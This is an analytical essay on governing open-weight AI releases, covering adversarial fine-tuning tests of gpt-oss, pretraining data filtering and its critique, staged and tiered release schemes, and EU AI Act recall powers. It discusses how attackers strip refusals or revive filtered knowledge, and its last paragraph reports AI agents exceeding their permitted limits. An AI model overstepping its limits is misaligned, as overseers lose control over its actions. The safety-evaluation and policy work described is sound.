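OpenAI published the gpt-oss study in August 2025, along with the model's weights. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had expertise, suitable data and strong training infrastructure but could not build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods to make gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two versions, as capable as they could in biology and cyberattacks. For biology, they trained it on specialist material and on using a web browser. For cyberattacks, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player must break into a system to find hidden text.

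OpenAI also tracks a third danger, AI systems that improve themselves. The researchers left it out because gpt-oss was far below the level that would worry them, and they did not expect modest fine-tuning to change that.

They measured the results against OpenAI's "High" capability level, which a model reaches in biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. They mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below High. For biology, they also compared it with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

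#### What the test found

In biology, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's benchmarks and did worse on the rest. On other tests by SecureBio, a non-profit working on biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 and scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. It fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The fine-tuned copy was generally the strongest of the open models. But on most of the tests, another open model was already as good, or nearly as good, as the version OpenAI meant to release, tested without a browser.

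The cyber results were weaker. Training improved scores on professional-level puzzles slightly, but within the margin of error, and o3 still did better. In five simulated computer networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed an attack unaided. The study reports some success with hints, but OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports none, perhaps because the two documents cover slightly different versions of the model. Most failures occurred because the model managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up on promising approaches too soon, problems that have little to do with hacking.

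OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either area. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might add slightly to the biological capability already available, without significantly advancing the frontier. These findings contributed to the decision to publish.

The finding that gpt-oss would add little risk in biology is fairly secure. The researchers did not fine-tune DeepSeek, Kimi or Qwen, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with those models and, if anything, exaggerated how much gpt-oss would add. For cyberattacks, they compared gpt-oss only with o3 and not with other open-weight models, so the evidence on marginal risk covers biology alone.

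The finding that gpt-oss stayed below High is less certain. The researchers had fairly little specialist training data, used simple tools and did not try adding back the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Most of their biology tests were harmless substitutes for the real task. They also warn against judging each release only by what it adds to the last one, since a series of small steps could take open models to a dangerous level without any single release appearing to be the cause.

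#### What the outside reviewers changed

OpenAI showed an early draft to METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, an outside expert. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 marked urgent.

Some of the changes could have altered the result. An existing test of laboratory procedures had overestimated the models' performance, so OpenAI corrected it and ran every model again. It also built a new test from 52 procedures that experts had used but that were not available online, so that a model could not have memorised the answers. At METR's suggestion, it trained gpt-oss on procedures containing deliberate mistakes. Finding such mistakes was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not yet beaten the experts. If gpt-oss had failed it only for lack of practice, the study would have made the model look safer than it was. OpenAI turned down other requests,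 including one to use a method of choosing the best of several attempts on every test.

In its own account of the review, METR (2025) says it asked OpenAI for clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them. METR could therefore judge how hard OpenAI had tried to draw out the model's capabilities, but not how close the model had come to the High threshold.

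The terms of the review were narrow in other ways. METR could recommend only what OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days, and OpenAI did not ask it whether the weights should be released. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR says it made one material edit at OpenAI's request and left its conclusions unchanged. The review clearly improved the test, but it was not an independent verdict on the release. A law that relied on outside testers would have to give them broader terms.

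### Filtering the training data

OpenAI had also tried to keep some dangerous knowledge out of gpt-oss by filtering hazardous material from the training data and using about half as much of several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found little sign that the reduction made a difference. The model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way.

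O'Brien (not the O'Brien who wrote *Deployment corrections*), Casper and colleagues (2025) tried much stricter filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. They reasoned that fine-tuning can easily revive knowledge that a model has learned to hide, but not knowledge it never learned. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model was trained on the full data and the others on filtered versions.

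The filter used a list of terms related to biological threats. The strict version removed every document that contained at least two of them, about 8% of the main training data. In a milder version, a small AI classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last phase of training and restored the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

The researchers tested the models on questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they first removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also used a second format that did not show the possible answers together. In that format the filtered models did no better than chance, while their scores in unrelated subjects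 did not fall.

#### How much fine-tuning it withstood

The team then tried to put the knowledge back. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of the relevant biology. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid one of the best older methods.

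The ten-thousand-step attacks took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues accept that this is not much computing power, and that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands. They suspect that good training text would be harder to get than computing power. The question set and its accompanying documents, which cover only fairly harmless material, cost more than $200,000 to produce. Their suspicion is reasonable for an attacker working alone, but they did not test it.

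#### Where it failed

Filtering failed when the researchers supplied the missing information in a scientific abstract alongside the question, because a filtered model could then answer much as the unfiltered one did. An attacker with a search tool could supply anything that is easy to find in the same way, although he could also read it himself. Adding one of the older safeguards helped against this, but no combination withstood fine-tuning and supplied text used together.

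Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on behaviour. Other researchers have removed toxic text from training data without reliably making their models harder to misuse. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise knowledge to give technical help but not to be abusive. They tested only small models, which were weaker than others of similar size, and used only multiple-choice questions, so the result may not carry over to a leading model.

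#### What changed in 2026

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes the central result. Different sets of weights can represent the same model, just as 2 × 6 and 3 × 4 both equal 12, but respond differently to further training. The critics changed the weights of the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model, which had learned from all the dangerous text, without changing the model they represented. They report that this reproduced the filtered model's resistance with few resources. If they are right, slow relearning is poor evidence that a model lacks the knowledge, and filtering itself may add little or no resistance. Filtered models would still start with less of the dangerous knowledge, but restoring it might not be hard.

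The dispute is also an example of testing after release. The *Deep Ignorance* team had published its models, so others could download them and challenge the claim. If a developer had relied on the original result to publish a dangerous model, the critics could have shown that the protection was weaker than it seemed, but nobody could have strengthened it in the copies already downloaded.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) applies data filtering to models trained on proteins instead of text. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made models of up to 3 billion parameters worse at handling those proteins, especially the larger models, without harming their performance on others. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went beyond filtering by actively suppressing medical knowledge during a model's main training. At 1 billion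 parameters, bringing the model up to the level of an unfiltered one took over 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone. But this test also measures resistance by the amount of fine-tuning required, so the critics' objection may apply to it.

Tse and colleagues still call filtering one of the most durable defences available, but they advise developers not to rely on it alone. Given the dispute, a regulator should not accept filtering as proof that a model is safe to publish, though it may be a sensible precaution.

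### Why a pass goes out of date

What people can do with published weights changes over time, even though the weights do not. A test measures a model together with the prompts, tools, training methods and computing power that the testers had at the time. *Deep Ignorance* shows this with a filtered model that failed a set of questions without the relevant text but did well when given it. A developer that had tested the model only without a search tool would have recorded a safety pass, which would have become misleading as soon as somebody connected a search tool.

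Cheaper computing can have a similar effect by letting users make more attempts. Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each attempt, the attempts are independent and the user can recognise a success. The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At a 1% success rate, ten attempts give about a 10% chance, a hundred give 63% and three hundred give 95%. A tester who stops after ten attempts will probably see no successes, while an attacker who can pay for three hundred will probably get at least one.

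Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking puzzle to solve 75% of them. They thought a well-funded attacker might make that many attempts in private, for example when searching public code for weaknesses, but that needing so many would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. Zhang cites work by the UK AI Security Institute which found that models succeeded at more cyber tasks when they could produce more text. Earlier tests had allowed too little text and so underestimated what the models could do.

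More effort does not always improve a model's results. When Wallace and colleagues had gpt-oss answer biology questions many times and took the most common answer, its scores did not improve. Their other methods for raising its scores in cyber tests added at most four percentage points. Some limits lie in the weights, and a weak model will not become dangerous just because years have passed. These experiments also varied the tools and computing within a single study, so they are indirect evidence of what a model will do with tools built several years later.

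Comparisons with other models can go out of date even faster, and in the opposite direction. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during testing, and OpenAI found them strong enough that gpt-oss no longer looked like a significant advance. As tools have improved since August 2025, the gpt-oss weights may have become more useful to an attacker, but their release almost certainly makes less difference now.

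Tse and colleagues recommend repeating the relevant tests whenever a developer materially changes the training, the tools or the form of release. This works for a new version or a hosted model. Once the weights are public, other people make the important changes, and the developer may not hear of them. The developer could still retest an old model every year and warn people about the results, but it could no longer withhold the model. The original release decision therefore has to include a margin for future improvement, and nobody has a reliable way to calculate how large that margin should be.

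### What a period of hosted access reveals

A developer can also learn from real users before it publishes the weights. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access through its own servers, and published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations.

| What the developer wants to know | While the model is hosted | After the weights are public |
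|---|---|---|
| How people really use the model | Records of requests and answers, as far as privacy rules allow | What users choose to report |
| Who tries to misuse it, and how | Attempts that the monitoring catches, linked to an account | Little, unless an attacker is caught or boasts |
| What goes wrong in practice | Incidents that the operator can trace and reproduce | Incidents that may involve an unknown version |
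| What modified copies do | Nothing about copies that outsiders will make later | Only what people publish or researchers happen to find |

The first three rows improve on laboratory tests because users bring tasks that no tester would have thought of, and attackers reveal what they want and which tricks they think will work. But a blocked request shows the operator only that somebody tried, not whether the model would have given useful help without the filter, which is what matters once the weights are released.

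Developers can learn little about modified copies from hosted access because hardly any exist yet. Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model, and Tse and colleagues note that this can override its safeguards, so an operator may see some of the problem. But the operator can refuse suspicious training data and close the account, and a serious attacker knows that it may be watching. If the developer has announced when it will publish the weights, the attacker also has good reason to wait until he can work in private. A few months with little sign of misuse on the company's servers may mean only that the most dangerous users have not started.

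Tse and colleagues suggest that, after publication, developers watch for abuse of similar hosted models, monitor modified copies that people post publicly and share incident reports. A developer can also try to embed a hidden mark in the weights to help it recognise models derived from them, but such marks are harder to preserve once other people can alter the model. None of these methods can detect a private copy on a disconnected computer.

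A hosted period is therefore most useful when the developer combines it with worst-case testing. If the records show many people asking for help with a particular kind of attack, the developer can take an internal copy without refusals, train it for that task and see how much help it gives. If the result is bad, the developer can still withhold the weights.

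## The forms a condition can take

A rule that sets conditions on publishing a model's weights must specify four things: what triggers the restriction, who decides, what evidence permits the next step, and what happens after a bad finding. Two hypothetical models help to compare the proposals. One is a small model trained on proteins and viral genomes, cheap enough for a university laboratory to build, that turns out to help design a pathogen. The other is a large general-purpose model that passes every test at launch and proves dangerous a year later.

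### Staged release

In 2024 Anthony Barrett, an AI risk researcher, proposed a waiting period in comments to NTIA, the US telecommunications agency. As quoted in NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, he wanted developers to start with controlled access and publish the weights only if "no substantial risks or harms have emerged over a sufficient time period" and they were confident that they had the risks of accident and misuse under control. NTIA listed mandatory staged release among the government's options but did not recommend restrictions at the time.

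Barrett's rule is cautious, since a developer that remains unsure does not release the weights. But the quoted passage does not specify how long a sufficient period is or how bad a substantial harm must be. The rule also gives developers a reason not to look for harms, because harms are less likely to "emerge" at a company that barely monitors its users. A regulator adopting the rule would have to set monitoring requirements as well as a waiting period.

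#### GPT-2

OpenAI had already tried staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that continued whatever text a user typed. OpenAI feared that people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it published the smallest version first and the larger ones over the next nine months.

| Date in 2019 | Largest version with public weights |
|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters |
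| May | 355 million |
| 20 August | 774 million |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion |

Meanwhile, OpenAI gave some outside researchers early access to the larger versions under legal agreements, and it reported their findings when it published the full model in November. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people rated the credibility of the largest model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million one. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the largest model's output, but the company considered the detector too unreliable to use alone. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

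OpenAI released the weights of progressively larger models, whereas Barrett's plan widens access to a single model. OpenAI's approach gave it a chance to see what people did with weights they could alter in private, which a hosted period cannot offer. The drawback is that a small version may not reveal what a large one can do. Credibility rose several times more between 355 and 774 million parameters than at the next step, so a developer watching only the smaller versions would have learned little about the larger ones.

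It is hard to tell whether the delay prevented anything. People may have used the nine months to prepare, or GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous. OpenAI named the factors it was weighing, including how soon others might copy the model, but did not name any result that would have stopped the release. Two recent Brown University graduates replicated the full model using about $50,000 worth of computing and published their version in August, more than two months before OpenAI released the original.

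#### GLM-5.3

Z.AI moved much faster with GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company announced the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. By the company's own figures, it scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of writing working attacks, up from 24.4 for the previous version. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the company said these abilities had developed faster than it expected, and that the weights were released on 28 August.

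TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) reported that Z.AI announced the two-week wait at the launch, before the extra safety evaluation had taken place. Z.AI could have postponed the release after a bad result, but a timetable fixed in advance looks more like a delay than a condition. Two weeks may be enough for security partners to run tests and repair some urgent flaws, but it is too short to learn much from ordinary use. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary limit with the lasting one at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable models for cyberattack work.

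#### Fine-tuning on the developer's servers

Thinking Machines, a developer of open-weight models, proposes an extra stage in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. Access would begin with a small group, widen to the public under monitoring, and might eventually extend to open weights. Before the weights are released, customers could fine-tune the model on the company's servers, and vetted safety researchers could study its internal workings. The developer would then see some of what happens when outsiders retrain the model, while it can still cut off their access.

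The company does not promise that every model will reach the last stage. At each point it would choose the most open option that the evidence supports, but it admits that it has not worked out what evidence should justify each step or what should halt the process. It based the release of its own Inkling models on a comparison with what people could already download. Four outside organisations tested the models, and the company fine-tuned copies to comply with harmful requests. It published the weights after concluding that they were unlikely to add material risk. This comparison can be used for a model behind the frontier, but not to approve the first open model to reach a new level of ability.

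### Tiers based on demonstrated risk

Staged release mainly controls when a model is released. A tiered scheme sorts models by risk and sets separate rules for each category, so a harmless model can be released without delay.

Özcan and colleagues propose that government AI safety institutes set the thresholds and testing methods, with help from specialists in fields such as biosecurity. Most models would stay open. If a model is above the threshold but valuable to science, its developer could let approved researchers download the weights or work with the model in a sandbox, a closed computing environment from which they cannot take the weights. A model with no safe form of release would stay unpublished.

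The proposal leaves the thresholds to the institutes, and its own example from biology suggests how hard they will be to set. The US National Academies examined specialised tools for designing proteins and other biological parts, and concluded that these could not yet produce a pandemic pathogen. The RAND Corporation looked mainly at general language models and warned that they were quickly approaching expert performance in biology. Both thought that making a biological weapon still took considerable expertise, but RAND was much more alarmed. An institute could therefore set quite different thresholds depending on which kind of model its advisers had studied.

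Tse and colleagues' framework for developers has three zones. A green model can go straight to open release if altered copies also pose an acceptable risk. A yellow model needs restricted or staged access, and a red one stays unpublished until the developer has re-evaluated it. The boundaries depend partly on society's defences, so a model might move from yellow to green if laboratories that make DNA to order began screening orders.

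Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, offer the most formal scheme. Tier 1 is for learning and allows open weights. Tier 2 is for research and development, with open or gated weights depending on the risk. Tier 3 is for models at or near the frontier, whose weights the public may not download. An independent body scores each system from 1 to 3 on capability (*C*), autonomy (*A*), the consequences of failure in its field (*D*), and its intended use and demonstrated safety (*S*). The highest score decides the tier:

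*T* = max(*T*<sub>C</sub>, *T*<sub>A</sub>, *T*<sub>D</sub>, *T*<sub>S</sub>)

Suppose a system scores 1 for capability and intended use, 2 for autonomy and 3 for its field. The formula puts it in Tier 3, even though its average score is below 2. A developer therefore cannot offset a serious danger with low scores elsewhere, or get a powerful model into Tier 1 by calling it educational. If the developer has not supplied the safety evidence, or testers have shown that they can remove the safeguards, the body can put the model a tier higher until better evidence arrives.

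The rule's drawback is that one mistaken high score is enough to restrict a harmless model. The formula specifies how to combine the scores, but assigning them is harder and remains largely a matter of judgement. Toh and Jain describe five levels of autonomy, from answering single prompts to acquiring resources and creating further agents, but for dangerous capabilities they mostly rely on thresholds that developers and regulators already use.

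### Gated access and licences

Özcan and colleagues base their system of approved downloads on those used in medical research. Researchers who want genetic and health records from dbGaP, an American database, or the UK Biobank have to apply and agree to security rules. A similar system for model weights would suit a specialised model better than a general one. Perhaps a few hundred laboratories need a model of viral proteins, and they have institutions that can vouch for them and reputations to lose. A general model may have millions of legitimate users, and Meta's experience with LLaMA showed that one leak among approved researchers is enough to defeat the restriction.

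A licence takes less work to run because the developer publishes the weights and forbids certain uses, without having to approve anyone. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. It found an explicit licence for 85% of them, but only 21.2% of the models' description pages referred to an acceptable use policy. About 61% of the models had permissive licences of the kind long used for ordinary software, which let people use the model for almost anything.

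Even where a policy exists, Chae and colleagues doubt that developers could often enforce it. American courts have been reluctant to enforce terms that people could reach only through a link and never accepted. Software licences rest on copyright, and courts may decide that weights have no human author and therefore no copyright. Some developers also release models under licences that conflict with their own policies. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models but releases most of them under the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants broad rights without such limits. Even a developer that could win in court would still have to find out what someone was doing on a private computer.

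GLM-5.3's licence sets a more realistic condition. *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (ilsoftware.it, 2026) reports that it requires a safety review by Z.AI for certain companies that sell access to the model and earn more than a set amount. Such companies are few, easy to find and worth suing, so the clause could improve safety for their customers. It does not stop someone who runs the model at home for a criminal purpose.

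### Starting from openness

The Manhattan Institute wants more open American models and sees irregular American releases as a main reason developers build on Chinese ones. It proposes that leading AI companies get the antitrust protection they are already asking Congress for only if they release models on a schedule and have them independently evaluated.

The institute admits that the range of suitable models is narrow. Each has to be good enough to compete with Chinese models and safe enough to publish, and its release must not give away the company's commercial secrets. The schedule could also pressure the evaluators. If customers have planned for a spring release, failing the model in March will be expensive and unpopular, so evaluators would need protection from the companies and from a government eager to overtake China. The trade also does not bind a company that declines the antitrust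 protection.

Dries Buytaert, the founder of the web publishing software Drupal, would rarely block a release. In *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on his website dri.es, he argues that responsibility belongs to whoever could have prevented the harm. He would hold developers responsible for testing, download sites for the origin and integrity of files, product builders for what a system is allowed to do, and users for deliberate misuse. He once wanted something like the Food and Drug Administration for software, but now prefers the way governments regulate driving, which has separate rules for carmakers, drivers and the bars that serve them.

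Buytaert makes an exception for catastrophes, meaning mass casualties or comparable damage to whole systems. Fraud and ordinary product failures do not count. Before blocking a model, a government would need clear evidence that publishing it would make such a catastrophe much easier to cause than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had reached this threshold, though he thought one eventually would.

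The requirement that a block must actually help is good, and any of the other schemes could adopt it. The demand for clear evidence is more debatable. Barrett and Buytaert would probably agree about a model that is plainly safe or plainly catastrophic. If the test results were worrying but inconclusive, however, Barrett would have the developer withhold the model, while Buytaert would let the developer publish it. Such results are likely to be common, since tests cannot prove a model safe. The choice between the two approaches depends on whether a mistaken release or a mistaken restriction would be worse. For a model that might help to start a pandemic, Barrett's default seems more sensible.

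### The designs side by side

| Design | Trigger | Who decides | What opens the next step | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release (Barrett) | A plan to publish weights | The developer, unless the law names an agency | Enough time without substantial harm, and confidence in risk management | The weights stay unpublished |
| Tiers (Özcan and colleagues) | A capability threshold | The developer, using standards from safety institutes | Evidence that the next form of access is safe | Access stays restricted, or the model stays unpublished |
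| Tiers (Toh and Jain) | The highest of four scores | An independent body | Evidence that supports a lower tier | Narrower access or a higher tier |
| Gated access | A request for the weights | The developer or an access committee | Proof of identity, purpose and security | Approval ends, and recipients should delete their copies |
| Licence terms | A forbidden use | The developer, then a court | Nothing, since the weights are already public | A lawsuit, if the developer finds out |
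| Scheduled release (Manhattan Institute) | A claim to antitrust protection | Independent evaluators | A passed evaluation | That model's weights stay unpublished |
| Two-part test (Buytaert) | Clear evidence of catastrophic risk | The government | Publication is the default | The government may block release if this would help |

The last column largely assumes that the bad finding comes before publication. Afterwards the designs differ little.

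### The small biology model

This model would fall far below a threshold based on computing power. A common estimate for training a language-type model is six operations per parameter for each token of data. If the biology model has 3 billion parameters and its developer trains it on a trillion tokens, the total is 6 × (3 × 10^9) × 10^12, or 1.8 × 10^22 operations. The European Union's threshold for its strictest duties on general-purpose models is 10^25, more than 500 times as much, and California's threshold is 10^26. The rescinded US executive order of 2023 set a lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but this model would have fallen below that too.

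Counting parameters has the same weakness. NTIA points out that people make sexual images of children with image models well below 10 billion parameters, the threshold it uses for dual-use foundation models.

Measured capability is a better trigger, but only if somebody runs the right test. A model that reads protein sequences may be unable to answer a written exam about laboratory work, so the usual chatbot tests would not reveal what it can do. Specialists would have to check whether it improves the design of something harmful and compare it with existing tools. In 2024, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told NTIA that it knew of no published evaluation of how much biological design models such as Evo and RFdiffusion would add to weapons design. A small laboratory today may still lack the money or expertise for such a study.

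The tiered schemes of Özcan and Tse and their colleagues would probably not cover this model, because both concern highly capable general-purpose systems. The Manhattan Institute's bargain is with the leading AI companies, so it would not cover a university. Barrett's waiting period could apply if the model counts as a foundation model, but a few hundred biologists using it for legitimate research might never reveal the danger. Buytaert's test would allow a block if somebody had already found clear evidence. Waiting for harm would be the worst approach, since the first sign might be an outbreak that nobody could trace to a model.

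Toh and Jain do best here, because they score a system's field separately and name biological design as a high-consequence one. The model could still end up in Tier 2, where some models have open weights. A narrower rule would work better, requiring developers that train on data about dangerous viruses to obtain a specialist test before publication, however small the model. It would affect few developers, and they would know from their training data that it applied to them. If the test result were bad, gated access would let most legitimate users carry on working.

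### The danger that appears after a year

A computing threshold would cover a large general model as soon as its developer finished training it. But exceeding the threshold only shows that the model deserves attention. If the rule then requires a test, the model could pass, the developer could publish the weights, and the danger could appear a year later in copies that nobody can recall.

Computing power is also a poor guide to which version of a model has become dangerous. According to TechNode, GLM-5.3 has the same base model as its predecessor, and Z.AI attributes its gains to further training. A regulator looking only at the computing power used to train the base model would have treated both versions alike, although the score for writing attacks had more than doubled.

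A waiting period reveals this danger only if it is long enough and the danger can appear on the developer's servers. GPT-2's nine months and GLM-5.3's two weeks would both have been too short. A developer still hosting a model after a year might well notice that better tools had made it dangerous, since its own customers would be using those tools. It would probably not notice a danger that came from extensive retraining in private, although fine-tuning on its servers might give it some warning.

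Toh and Jain would keep this model off download sites if it were near the frontier at launch, so the operator could still withdraw it when the danger appeared. But if Tier 3 is defined relative to the frontier, the model may have dropped to Tier 2 within a year and become eligible for open release just before its danger emerged. A regulator would therefore have to retest a model before moving it down a tier.

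Under the Manhattan Institute's plan, the model would pass its evaluation and be released on schedule. Buytaert would also let the developer publish it, since nobody would have clear evidence of catastrophe at launch. Gated access offers a little more protection because the developer could ask known recipients to delete their copies, but some copies of a popular model would have leaked by then.

| Trigger | Small biology model | Danger after a year |
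|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Misses it | Selects the model for scrutiny but does not reveal the danger |
| Measured capability | Catches it if specialists run the right test | Misses it at launch, but retesting may catch it while the weights are private |
| Evidence of harm | Probably too late | Useful only while the weights are private |

These triggers work better in sequence than as alternatives. Computing power and hazardous training data are easy to check, so they can determine which models need thorough testing. Measured capability, including the capability of a copy fine-tuned to be as dangerous as possible, is a better basis for deciding whether to release a model. Evidence of harm can then justify withdrawing a model that is still hosted or gated, or withholding its successor.

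This sequence would probably catch the biology model, but it would miss the general model if the developer published that model soon after the test. To catch it, a regulator would have to make developers keep some models private even after those models had passed every test. The regulator could not use the test results to decide how long to wait, because at launch the model that later becomes dangerous looks the same as the harmless ones.

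## What the law requires of open releases

Neither the European Union nor the United States requires developers to get permission before they publish a model's weights. The EU comes closer, because it obliges the developers of the most capable models to test them and reduce their risks, and can fine those that don't. American lawmakers and officials have considered several restrictions since 2023, but so far each one has been voluntary, has not applied to published weights or has not become law.

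### What open models escape in the EU

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which are large models that can do many different tasks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. The small biology model discussed earlier would probably meet neither condition, since it took fewer operations to train and generates proteins. The Act calls the company that places a model on the market its provider. Offering the weights for download in the EU counts as placing the model on the market, even if the provider is based elsewhere.

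The European Commission's *Article 53* requires providers to document how they trained and tested the model, inform companies that build products on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it, and must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The Commission adds that the provider must not monetise the model, so a developer that charges large companies for a licence may not qualify.

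| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, if the provider is abroad | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy and summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk assessment, adversarial testing, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

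The Commission justifies the exemption by saying that open models support research and are already transparent. They are only partly transparent. Anyone can test published weights, but the weights do not show how the developer tested the model or what it found. Those results are part of the documentation that the provider no longer has to prepare for the authorities.

#### Models with systemic risk

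The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, which are as capable as the most advanced models and could seriously affect public health, safety or security across the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can add a model below that threshold if it is just as capable. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model does not belong in the group.

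There is good reason to treat open and closed models alike here, because openness can replace some of the paperwork but does not make a dangerous model safer. Still, some of the extra duties fit open weights badly. Providers must protect their models from theft, for example, but anyone can download open weights once they are published. Providers must also track and report serious incidents, although the provider of an open-weight model will hear only of those that somebody reports or investigates.

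The duty to assess and reduce risks is more useful, because a provider can carry it out before anyone downloads the model. It resembles a conditional restriction, since a provider that published a model despite alarming test results would risk a fine. But the provider makes the first judgement and can publish without waiting for the Commission to agree.

### The power to recall a model

If the Commission is worried about a model, it can demand information and then evaluate the model itself. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can appoint independent experts to evaluate the model and can require access to it, including its source code.

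*Article 93* lets the European Commission request three kinds of measures from a provider "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission can ask the provider to comply with its ordinary duties. If an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU, it can ask the provider to reduce that risk. It can also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Before any request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

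Although the article calls these measures requests, a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply can be fined. The European Commission's *Article 101* caps the fine at 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The limit is therefore €300 million for a provider with a turnover of €10 billion and €15 million for one with a turnover of €100 million. The Commission must hear the provider before fining it, and the Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

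#### What a recall order could do about published weights

A provider could switch off its hosted version and delete its official downloads within a day, but it could not retrieve the copies that other people already had.

The Commission would struggle to fine a provider for failing to do something impossible, because the failure must be intentional or negligent and the fine must be proportionate. It would have a better case if the provider had not properly assessed the risks before publishing the weights. A fine in that case would punish the provider for the original release and might make the next developer more careful, but it would not remove the existing copies.

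Article 93 also applies only to providers. Under the Commission's guidelines, people who modify a model become providers only if they use more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, somebody who removes its refusals and posts the result would have to use more than 10^25 operations to count as a provider, and removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. The Commission could therefore order the original developer to recall the model but could not use Article 93 against the people distributing the more dangerous versions. The threshold sensibly protects small companies that adapt models for ordinary purposes, but it leaves a large gap in any recall. Other laws might apply to some of the distributors or the sites they use.

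The power would be more useful before release. A provider may know months in advance that a model will exceed 10^25 operations, and it must notify the Commission within two weeks of finding out. The Commission could then ask questions while the weights were still private, and perhaps ask the provider not to publish them. It is unclear how early the Commission can use Article 93, because the article refers to restricting a model's availability on the market, and the model would not yet be on the market. This uncertainty would largely disappear if the provider already offered a hosted version in the EU, which is another advantage of starting with hosted access.

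#### How the Commission has used its powers

Providers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. These models include DeepSeek R1-0528, one of the open-weight models OpenAI used for comparison in its gpt-oss tests.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in the EU, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One set of requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and how providers monitor their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published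 proper summaries of their training data. Providers of open weights will find the monitoring question hard to answer because they have no records of private use.

In September, *EU-Kommission* (2026), a summary of a Heise report in the German trade publication etailment, linked the requests to incidents in which AI agents had exceeded their permitted limits. A Commission spokesperson said it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control. The Commission was also building secure test environments so that it would not have to rely on what providers told it.

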